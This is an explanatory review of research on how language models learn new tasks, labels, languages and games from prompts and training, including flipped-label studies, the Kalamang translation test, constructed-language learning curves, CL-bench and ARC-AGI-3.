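Random labels remove information without giving the model anything else to learn. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, instead flipped the labels in a prompt with 16 examples per class, marking every positive review negative and every negative review positive. They scored the model's answers against the normal labels, so a model following the flipped examples should score below 50 per cent.

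Accuracy for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. If it had reversed all its usual answers, it would have scored 9.7 per cent. Small models barely changed their answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge appears with scale, but size can't be the whole explanation. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, yet its accuracy fell only to chance, and they had to group it with the small models.

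The large models' behaviour has at least two Bayesian explanations. They may learn more from each example, or they may start with a higher prior for "the usual task with the answers reversed" because they have read more puzzles and word games. The flipped-label score alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can make it look like a worse learner in one test and a better one in another. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions fine-tuned in this way. When all labels were flipped, the original models scored as low as 31 per cent by following the flipped labels, while the fine-tuned ones never fell below chance. When the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the smallest fine-tuned model beat its original by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning improved learning from examples but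 strengthened reliance on prior knowledge even more.

Results with flipped labels also challenge the strict Bayesian account. If a Bayesian learner gives the reversed task any prior probability, enough examples should make it as good at that task as at the normal one. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared the two tasks at the largest number of examples tested, averaging over 100 random selections. The LLaMA and Falcon models usually still did significantly worse with flipped labels. Either the prompts were too short for the models to catch up, or the models were not updating as the theory requires.

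The results also depend on the stage of pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) repeated the flipped-label test throughout pretraining on eight datasets and found that models frequently switched between following the examples and following memorised associations. On film reviews, small models consistently followed the memorised associations, while large ones often followed the examples. A single result from a finished model may therefore partly reflect when its developers happened to stop training.

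### Separating the two abilities

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, made the distinction between task recognition and task learning testable. Recognition uses the texts and the labels in a prompt but not the way they are paired, while learning depends on the pairing. To measure them separately, Pan and colleagues gave the same questions to models under three conditions:

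- **Gold:** an ordinary prompt with correct labels, which allows both abilities to contribute.
- **Random:** the same prompt with randomly chosen labels, which leaves only recognition.
- **Abstract:** a prompt with no description of the task and with numbers, letters or symbols for labels, which requires learning.

Number labels still carry associations (models tended to connect "0" with negative sentiment), so Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned labels to classes for every prompt. This prevented such a preference from improving a model's score across the whole test.

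The experiments tested three model families on 16 datasets. With random labels, performance barely changed with model size or the number of examples. A GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples, and larger models did not do much better. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large models improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well with abstract labels as with correct natural labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but still scored lower with abstract labels.

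With abstract labels, the curve was flatter for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another than for judging sentiment. Letters and numbers worked better as labels than symbols did, perhaps because they are more common in training text. A flat curve with abstract labels can therefore result from an unfamiliar format as well as from slow learning.

This explains why Min and colleagues found so little effect from random labels. Most of their experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion weights, and at that scale performance differs little between correct and random labels. The gap widens with larger models and longer prompts because only task learning improves.

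A larger model doesn't always make better use of its examples. Štefánik and Kadlčík (2022), in *Can In-context Learners Learn a Reasoning Concept from Demonstrations?*, compared randomly chosen examples with ones that required the same reasoning as the test question. For instance, before a question about which appliance could help someone cook, a model might see other questions that depended on one thing generating another. Most models, whatever their size, did not consistently benefit from the shared reasoning. The exception was T0, which benefited in seven of eight comparisons. Its developers had fine-tuned it on only 35 tasks, while some of the other models were trained on more than 1,600. Štefánik and Kadlčík suggest that models trained on a great many tasks may try to match a new task to something from their training. If so, a broad prior can sometimes interfere with learning from examples.

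Recognising a known task and learning a new one may interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### Evidence of learning beyond recognition

A cleaner test uses material that cannot have been in the training data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built sequences of randomly chosen tokens. In the simplest task, the prompt contained a random sequence, some unrelated tokens and then the start of the same sequence, and the model had to supply the next token. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Every model with at least 410 million weights was right 93 to 100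 per cent of the time.

Performance still depended on the training data. Models copied less accurately when the sequences used rarer tokens, and in the largest Pythia model the correlation between accuracy and a measure of rarity was −0.76. A program that copied whatever came before would handle rare tokens as accurately as common ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor the execution of a fixed symbolic rule.

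Small changes to the task could also have a large effect on accuracy. In another test, each example was a list of four random tokens followed by one of them, always from the same position. The largest Pythia model was right 90 per cent of the time when the answer was the last of the four, but 22 per cent when it was the second, which is below the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four at random. A person would probably see the rule after two or three examples.

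The copying result rules out memorised answers, but the task itself may still be familiar. Ordinary text is full of repeated names, quotations and lists, so "continue the earlier sequence" may have a high prior even when the sequence is new. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) raises the more general possibility that a model appears to succeed outside what it was trained on because the new task is compatible with structures it encountered during training.

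Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied a structure that models could learn only from the prompt. They placed 16 or 25 unrelated words at random on a grid and gave models a long sequence of words in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. (For words arranged along a line, they listed neighbouring pairs instead.) They then examined the models' representations, which are the lists of numbers that encode each word internally. As the sequence grew, the representations of neighbouring words generally became more alike, and distances between representations came to match distances on the grid. The words' ordinary meanings could not have produced this match, so the models had learned the arrangement from the prompt.

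Using the representations was much harder than forming them. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights reliably continued the sequence when their output came directly after it. They struggled when the sequence was in a user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although only a few formatting tokens came in between and the representations were just as good. In another test, the prompt also included up to ten examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid", and the models had to apply the rule to another word. The best accuracy was around 40 per cent. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call representations that a model forms but does not use "inert".

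GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models solved the problem almost perfectly once told the layout. Both families date from 2025, and stronger models have replaced them, so the result may not hold for current systems.

Measured learning speed would therefore depend on which task the experimenter used. The model would appear to learn quickly if the experimenter plotted how well it continued the sequence, but it might appear to learn almost nothing if they plotted how well it applied a rule to the grid. The second curve would not show knowledge that the model had acquired from the prompt itself.

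*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines where examples take effect inside Llama-3-8B. The researchers gave the model examples that shared a factual relation, then disrupted the examples so that they no longer did, which lowered the model's accuracy. The model represents each token in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers copied the part of the representation lying in a particular 68 to 73 of these dimensions from the intact prompt into the disrupted one. This restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while copying everything else restored none. Inserting the part that belonged to a different relation redirected the model's answers to that relation.

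That looks like a compact signal for which relation to apply, much as the Bayesian account would predict. But the test used facts the model already knew, so it is better evidence about recognising a relation than about learning one. The accompanying theory also shows how prior knowledge of structure can speed up learning, even when the rule itself is new to the learner. Suppose a rule is a weighted sum of 4,000 features, with no noise. A learner that knows nothing else needs about 4,000 examples to find the weights. If it already knows the 70 directions along which all such rules vary, it needs only about 70.

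In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), De Wynter argues that in-context learning satisfies the mathematical definition of learning but generalises to unseen tasks only to a limited extent. His experiments tried to account for memorisation, pretraining and the wording of prompts. With many examples, accuracy became insensitive to the model and the prompt style. TechTalks (2025) reports that accuracy often peaked at 50 to 100 examples, and that prompts with jumbled instructions eventually did almost as well as clear ones.

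By contrast, performance in Min and colleagues' tests plateaued at eight examples. If models differ at five examples but converge by a hundred, a comparison at five mostly measures differences in speed or starting knowledge, and the models may be able to learn the same amount. De Wynter also found that accuracy varied between tasks with similar formal structure. This is hard to reconcile with a general learning ability, because an efficient general learner should find such tasks about equally easy.

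### What a curve on arbitrary labels adds

With natural labels, a model can start well above chance, and its accuracy can rise even if it doesn't use the pairing of texts and answers, perhaps only because the examples show which labels are allowed. If arbitrary labels are assigned afresh for each prompt, earlier training can't reveal which label goes with which class. Every model should then start at chance on average, and any rise above chance has to come from the pairings in the prompt. Equal starting levels also make the learning curves easier to compare.

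Success with arbitrary labels can't show that a model learned a new category. Suppose a model already knows that it should sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. There are only two ways to assign "foo" and "bar" to these classes, so the model needs just one bit of information, which a single example can supply. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, even large models kept improving well beyond one example. One likely reason is that the prompts did not describe the task, so the models first had to discover that the labels tracked sentiment and not, say, topic or length, which is also task recognition. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of task recognition, in which a model connects the patterns in a prompt to concepts from pretraining.

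A test of whether a model can learn a new category must use an unfamiliar category as well as an unfamiliar name. Wei and colleagues labelled sets of numbers "foo" or "bar" according to a weighted sum of the numbers, and found that sufficiently large models could learn the rule. Niu and colleagues labelled lists according to whether they contained a particular random token. The largest Pythia model was right 99 per cent of the time when the list contained nothing else, but 67 per cent of the time when it also contained ten distracting tokens, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

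An experimenter can roughly estimate how much a familiar category helps by comparing it with an unfamiliar one under the same arbitrary labels. Suppose a model needs four examples to sort reviews by sentiment into "foo" and "bar", and forty to sort strings into the same labels by the alphabetical "dax" rule. The labels can't account for the extra 36 examples. The difference may come partly from the model's prior for each rule and partly from the rules' difficulty, so the experimenter would need several unfamiliar rules of matched complexity to separate the two effects.

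## Learning an unfamiliar language or rule system from a text

Learning a language takes more than learning one new category, because a learner must match thousands of words to their meanings and work out how the words combine. Researchers have used Kalamang, a Papuan language, to test whether a model can do this from material in its prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) describes Kalamang as having virtually no web presence, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in pretraining.

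Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced the test, Machine Translation from One Book, in 2024. A model has to translate sentences between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. The grammar book is about 500 pages long and is meant to describe the language for linguists, not to teach it.

### Examples and explanations in the grammar book

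Tanzer and colleagues suggested that models that accept very long prompts could learn to translate from the book. But the book contains both grammar explanations and over a thousand translated example sentences, and the original test did not separate their effects. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the test used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. The person who provided the human comparison may have learned from the test sentences while translating them.

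Aycock and colleagues split the book into examples and explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one. A wrong translation still gets some points for shared letters or names.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
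|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few of the book's examples, chosen for each test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. They did slightly better than the whole book in translation into English. In translation into Kalamang, they scored 3.6 points lower than the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues put the same examples into a regular format with word-by-word glosses.

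With the explanations alone, the model's score for translating into Kalamang was still double its score with no material. Vocabulary can explain this gain without the model having learned any grammar. Across prompts, the score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. All the scores were close to this trend, and the explanations did not raise the score beyond it.

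This affects how to count experience. On a learning curve plotted against tokens, the model would seem to gain almost nothing from the last 80,000 tokens of the book, and 800 well-chosen tokens would beat all 99,600 when translating into Kalamang. Counting how many of the needed words the prompt covers gives a much more regular curve. (The 800 tokens are not the whole cost, because someone first had to collect the full set of examples to choose from.)

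Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one chip. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, though it did worse when translating into English. So a good score on this test doesn't require reading a grammar the way a linguist would.

### Training models to use such material

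A model may make little use of a grammar book because it has never practised using one. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave two small models that practice. The training set covered seven languages with published grammars and four varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland, but not Kalamang. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and usually two passages from a grammar. The model produced several translations for each prompt, and training made it more likely to produce translations like the highest-scoring ones. For comparison, Šnajdr and colleagues trained other copies of the models to imitate the correct translations.

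They then tested the models on Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which was in the training set. These are the average scores for one of the two models, Qwen3-4B, on a measure similar to chrF++.

| Version of the model | Without the material | With the material |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 13 | 18 |
| Trained to imitate correct translations | 14 | 9 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 12 | 27 |

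Without the material, the model was no better at these languages after reinforcement learning than before, so the training can't have taught it the languages themselves. But the training tripled the benefit of the material, from 5 points to 15. Imitation produced a model that did worse with the material than without it. That model was the best on the Romansh varieties, and it kept most of its lead without the material, which suggests that it had memorised Romansh vocabulary.

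How fast a model learns from a text therefore depends partly on a trainable skill, separate from what it knows about the subject. This skill is one of Chollet's meta-learning priors. Two models with the same knowledge of Kalamang could get very different scores because one had practised on other grammar books. "Unseen" here means only that the languages were missing from this extra training. Aycock and colleagues treat Guarani as a language that models have already seen in pretraining, so the Kalamang result is less confounded by prior exposure. The score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6.

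Grammar still contributed little. When Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training with one kind of material missing each time, the score for translating into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the translated sentences, and only 1.5 without the grammar passages. This is weak evidence that the model can't use grammar, because the researchers chose the passages by how closely their spelling matched the sentence. A passage can repeat a word from the sentence without containing the rule needed to translate it.

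*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) trains the Kalamang material into a model's weights. It breaks the text into small units, such as single grammar rules, and has a model write practice questions that draw on some of them. The model answers each question with the relevant units in its prompt, and a copy of the model learns to give the same answers without them. On three tests, including Kalamang, the trained copies roughly matched or beat models that had the text in their prompts.

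Asawa and colleagues call the method sample-efficient because people supply only three example questions, which the method turns into as many as 16,000 practice questions. For Kalamang, the copy went through its practice set five times. Learning is therefore very fast when measured by human examples but ordinary when measured by training examples. Asawa and colleagues also judge that the Kalamang test calls for memorisation more than reasoning, which fits the finding that vocabulary predicts the score.

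### Borrowed and invented vocabularies

Comparing constructed languages, which people invented deliberately, can show how much a model gains when a new language resembles ones it already knows. Kalamang can't show this because it is only one language. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, August 2026) collects translated sentences and word lists for 21 constructed languages. Sixteen have vocabularies borrowed or adapted from natural languages, while those of the other five, including Klingon from *Star Trek* and Tolkien's Quenya, were invented from scratch.

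A sentence saying that all human beings are born free and equal begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" in Interlingua, which borrows its vocabulary from existing languages, and "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf" in Kotava, whose vocabulary is invented. An English speaker who knows some Spanish can guess much of the Interlingua but none of the Kotava.

Jeong and colleagues first tested 12 models without any training. The ten with published weights averaged 35.2 on chrF++ when translating borrowed languages into English, but 14.5 for invented ones. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. Borrowed words can raise a score even if the model only copies the English sentence, so Jeong and colleagues also subtracted the score for copying. The ten models then scored −1.8 when translating from English into the invented languages, which means that copying the English sentence would have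 scored higher.

By contrast, the two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored nearly the same on borrowed languages (33.8) and invented ones (31.1) when translating into English, after the same subtraction. Their Klingon translations of "A woman is reading" also matched the reference exactly. The most likely explanation is that they had learned some of these vocabularies in pretraining, since dictionaries and fan sites for Klingon and Quenya are on the web.

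To check the role of vocabulary, Jeong and colleagues searched the published pretraining data of one model, OLMo-2, for passages from each language. The model tended to translate the borrowed languages better when it had more exposure to them, with a correlation of 0.73 in one translation direction and 0.56 in the other. They found no such relationship for the invented languages, but there were only five, all with low scores, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

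They also gave models the closest dictionary entry for each word in the sentence. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores for translating into English by 9.8 points for invented languages and 5.1 for borrowed ones. For OLMo-2, the gains were 8.2 and 6.2. A word list helps most where the model can't guess the words, so the smaller gain for borrowed languages is a rough sign of how much of the list the model already knew. The larger gain for invented languages doesn't show that models learn them more readily.

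### What the training curves show

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on each of the eight languages with more than 20,000 sentence pairs. They tested it each time the number of training tokens doubled. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation from English.

| Language | Before training | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
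| Interlingua (borrowed) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Ido (borrowed) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 44.4 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| Lojban (borrowed) | 9.0 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 26.6 | 43.5 |
| Quenya (invented) | 8.6 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 50.7 | 68.3 |
| Klingon (invented) | 7.9 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 34.9 | 56.5 |
| Average of six borrowed | 33.0 | 39.0 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 57.2 |
| Average of two invented | 8.3 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 42.8 | 62.4 |

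On average, performance on the borrowed languages starts high and improves smoothly. Performance on the invented ones stays low for about 16,000 tokens, then rises steeply and ends higher than on the borrowed ones. Three other models showed similar patterns.

The simplest explanation is that pretraining had already supplied most of the vocabulary of a language like Interlingua. Further training only had to correct spellings and endings, so the gain was immediate but modest. Spanish and French are almost no help in working out what a Klingon word means, so a model has to learn each word separately, and its score stays low until it knows enough of them to get parts of a sentence right. In the Bayesian terms used earlier for tasks in a prompt, a low prior delays the rise in the score.

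Lojban supports this explanation because it is an exception to the classification. Jeong and colleagues count it as borrowed because its designers derived its words from natural languages. But the designers altered the words so much that the resemblance is hard to see, and Lojban's curve looks like that of an invented language. The curve seems to depend on whether the model can recognise the words, whatever their history.

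The delay looks more dramatic than it was because the horizontal axis of the published curves is logarithmic, with each step doubling the amount of training. The invented languages' average dipped in the first 2,000 tokens. Between about 8,000 and 33,000 tokens, it rose by roughly 3 points per 10,000 tokens. That rate fell below 2 points between 66,000 and 131,000 tokens, and below 0.2 points in the second half of training. Improvement per token was therefore fastest early on, and the "steep climb" is mostly a long period of slowing gains compressed into a few steps of the axis.

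The invented languages' greater room to improve also cannot fully explain the difference. When Jeong and colleagues divided each gain by the largest gain possible, the curves still had different shapes. A rough calculation from the averages gives the same result. After 16,384 tokens, the model had closed 9 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for borrowed languages and 2 per cent for invented ones. By the end, it had closed 36 and 59 per cent respectively, so which group it learned faster depends on when the measurement stops.

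These runs all started from the same model and used the same training settings, so differences between the curves can't reflect differences in general learning ability. The amount of training needed to reach a score of 50 still varied widely by language. The model scored above 50 in Interlingua before any training. It needed between 131,000 and 262,000 tokens to reach 50 in Quenya and more than 524,000 in Klingon, and it had not reached 50 in Lojban after a million.

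Ido began 29 points ahead of Quenya but took longer to pass 50. The two languages had different test sentences, which may not be equally hard. Each language's training and test sentences also came from the same collections, so stock phrases could have helped more in some languages than in others. The main experiment included only two languages in its invented group, both made for fiction. Jeong and colleagues addressed this by training on Kotava, which its creator meant for international use. Kotava's curve closely followed the other two until its much smaller supply of sentences ran out.

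The model learned more than how to match words. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers describe most things by combining them. Jeong and colleagues tracked how the model translated "My hovercraft is full of eels". The untrained model left "eels" in English. After 262,144 tokens, it used phrases meaning "water-moving house" for the hovercraft and "rope fish" for the eel, as the reference translation does. This shows that it had learned how the language works, although it may have seen these phrases in training.

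### Rules and procedures that exist only in the prompt

In a language test, a model can still use most of its knowledge of the world, since a Kalamang sentence about a dog describes an ordinary dog. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tries to make the subject matter new as well. Experts wrote 500 texts containing, for example, the laws and court precedents of a fictional country, the rules of a new game, or the manual for an imaginary product. To make the material new, they invented it, altered real facts and definitions, or used very recent or obscure documents. A model must use the texts to complete 1,899 tasks.

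In one task, the text documents the software commands for a fleet of delivery drones. A user who wants to send hazardous cargo in gusting wind asks for a command that skips the safety checks, but no such command exists. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one, but its alternative left out the documented command for requesting airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. It failed the task because it met only two of the four requirements.

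Experts wrote an average of about 17 such requirements per task, and another model checks each answer against them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2 per cent of tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Scores were lowest, averaging 11.8 per cent, when a model had to find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment instead of applying stated rules.

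Dou and colleagues then removed the texts and gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks. It solved 0.9 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent with the texts, so nearly all its successes depended on something in them. Without this control, the 23.7 per cent could have reflected general legal knowledge, if the experts' fictional laws were close enough to real ones, or memory of the obscure documents, if they were in the training data after all. In either case the model would also have succeeded without the texts. The method works even when nobody can inspect the training data, so it usefully complements direct searches for contamination.

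This control can miss prior knowledge, however, because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every requirement. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1, given the texts, met 76 per cent of individual requirements but solved only about 23 per cent of tasks. Failures cluster in the harder tasks; if they were spread at random, a model that met 76 per cent of requirements would meet all 17 in only about one task in a hundred. So a model could already know a fair amount of a task's content and still solve almost nothing without the text. A more sensitive control would be the share of individual requirements the model meets without the text.

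Zhong and colleagues classified all of those requirements and found that 55 per cent clearly test local conventions, 23 per cent clearly test the content of the text, and the rest are ambiguous. For instance, a text about logging events might require a particular warning whenever a number is missing from the sequence. A model that notices the missing number but words the warning differently fails. When GPT-5.1 failed a task by a single requirement, that requirement was a convention of this sort three quarters of the time.

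Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the text's conventions, draft an answer, check it against the list and fix any violations. In July 2026, this raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6 to 28.1 per cent, the highest score reported in either study. The model did worse with a list made for a different task than with no list, so the extra steps alone can't explain the gain. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, which may score higher.

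When asked to list the conventions, the model found 94 per cent of those in the scoring requirements. It had failed to apply conventions it could extract from the text, much like the models that learned a grid of words from a prompt but couldn't use it. A low CL-bench score is therefore poor evidence that a model learned little from the text.

### New content and transfer

A CL-bench task may supply only new data for a method the model already knows, so even a perfect score would not mean that everything the model needed was new. One task gives the positions of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and asks at what angle it entered. The physics is in any textbook, but the model cannot answer without the positions. The task therefore passes the no-context control, which removes the text to show that the model needs information from it, even though the model does not have to learn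 a new law.

Differences between subject areas suggest that models do better when the form of reasoning is familiar. All ten models solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that required finding and applying provisions in a set of regulations, while most solved under 15 per cent of those based on a new mathematical system. Both kinds of task come with stated rules, but models have seen many regulations in training, so they may already know how to use a new set. However, the mathematical tasks may be harder, and Dou and colleagues did not establish how well people would do on either kind.

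The texts with altered facts are more informative because a model's existing knowledge leads it to the wrong answer. If an expert changes a scientific definition, a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the new definition. Separate scores for invented, altered and obscure material would show whether models do worse when the text contradicts what they know than when it only adds new information.

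The evidence that models learn a new language's words is much stronger than the evidence that they learn its grammar. Gemini's Kalamang scores tripled when it had the book, and Qwen's Quenya score rose from under 9 to over 68 with training. Aycock and colleagues tested grammar more directly by asking Gemini to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with its words out of order, where guessing would score 50 per cent. When only two neighbouring words were swapped, every kind of material raised accuracy by around 7 points over no material, but the results were still poor. In English, the same model was right at least 99 per cent of the time.

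Across versions of this test, the best prompt combined the book's examples with a list of Kalamang's grammatical features, such as its word order, in standard linguistic terms. It scored up to 8 points higher than a prompt containing the whole book. The model could evidently use grammar when someone had already described it in familiar categories. The model learned something new about Kalamang this way, but it relied on prior knowledge of how languages tend to differ.

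An experimenter could measure vocabulary and grammar learning separately with three artificial languages: one with invented words in English word order, one with English words and an invented grammar, and one with both invented. If a model learned the first quickly and the second slowly, its success with a real language would mostly reflect learning vocabulary. If it were slow only on the third, that would suggest difficulty in learning both at once. The experimenter would also need to test the model on each language without the text, since it might do well on English words in a strange order without having learned the grammar.

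## Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

In the language tests, the model was given evidence that people had chosen, but in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games, it has to gather its own by making moves and seeing what changes. The model isn't told the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, produced the games. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies his idea of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition by counting how many actions a player needs to win a game it has never seen.

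### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, although most games allow only some of these. The game then shows the new grid, which stays still until the next turn. At launch, the prompt told models that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win, and how to send their moves.

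In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what each key does and that the aim is to copy a pattern shown at the top left.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, which random play sometimes wins. Later levels combine what the player should have learned earlier, and the designers rejected any level beyond the tutorial that was too easy to win by chance. They also tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. Like Chollet's original ARC puzzles, the games assume only basic notions, which here include gravity. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined.

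There are 135 games, and 110 of them are private. ARC Prize takes its official scores from 55 "semi-private" games, which it has to send to the companies' servers to test their models. The companies agree not to keep the data.

### How the score works

The score compares a model's actions with those of people playing for the first time. About ten members of the public tried each game, with no instructions. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the median player as the baseline. If h is that player's number of actions and a is the model's, then

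level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and h ÷ a]².

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A model that also takes 20 scores 100 per cent. One that takes 25 scores (20 ÷ 25)², or 64 per cent, and one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so the slowest possible success earns 4 per cent. (The formula allows a very fast model up to 132 per cent for a level, although the report's text puts the maximum at 115.)

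Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the last level is worth 6/21 of the total. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first five of six levels can get at most 15/21, or 71 per cent, however fast it was. The final score is the average over all games.

All this makes very low scores hard to interpret. If every game had six levels, a model that finished only the tutorials, each at the slowest permitted pace, would score about 0.2 per cent. So would a model that finished one tutorial in 25 at human pace and nothing else.

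In *momom2's shortform*, the online commenter momom2 accuses ARC Prize of designing the metric to guarantee high human scores and punish anything below human level. The criticism is fair when applied to the launch publicity, in which ARC Prize contrasted humans, who "can solve 100%" of the games, with models that scored under 1 per cent. These are different measures, because the human figure means only that at least two people completed each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which players completed 145, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the models' scale, which is still far above the models' scores at launch.

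### From under 1 per cent to 100

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The dates from July onward are those in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.20% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
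| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept between moves | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The test conditions changed over time. When Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5 per cent around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also announced a new prompt, which invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms the July record but says there was time to test only one reasoning setting. The November scores have no label for the set-up.

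The games showed differences between models that a static test did not. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the examples are given, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent and Opus 5 scored 90.4. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7 per cent there but only 2.55 per cent on the games. Evidently, a model can be good at working out rules from given examples and still be poor at finding them by experiment.

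### Why the spring models failed

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, examines 160 recordings of games together with the models' written reasoning. Most often, a model identified what an action did but never turned it into a general rule. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never formed a plan to copy the pattern by rotating the container and then dipping it. It scored zero on the game, which 8 of 11 people completed.

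The models also mistook new games for ones they already knew, which is a failure of task recognition. They interpreted what they saw as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, then wasted moves testing those games' rules. A model that had read less about video games might have had fewer wrong assumptions to discard.

Winning a level did not always help either. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter there, but the second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus, still working from the wrong theory, never got past it. Its score for the whole game was 2.04 per cent, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for the first level, so by action count alone Opus seemed to have made a respectable start at learning the game.

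ARC Prize found that Opus settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but did not commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. Part of this may have had a cause outside the model, as OpenAI found when it investigated its next model's low score.

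### The effect of memory

The model plays through a harness, a program that sends it each new grid and passes its moves back to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. This could well lead a model to keep reconsidering ideas it had already dealt with, as GPT-5.5 did.

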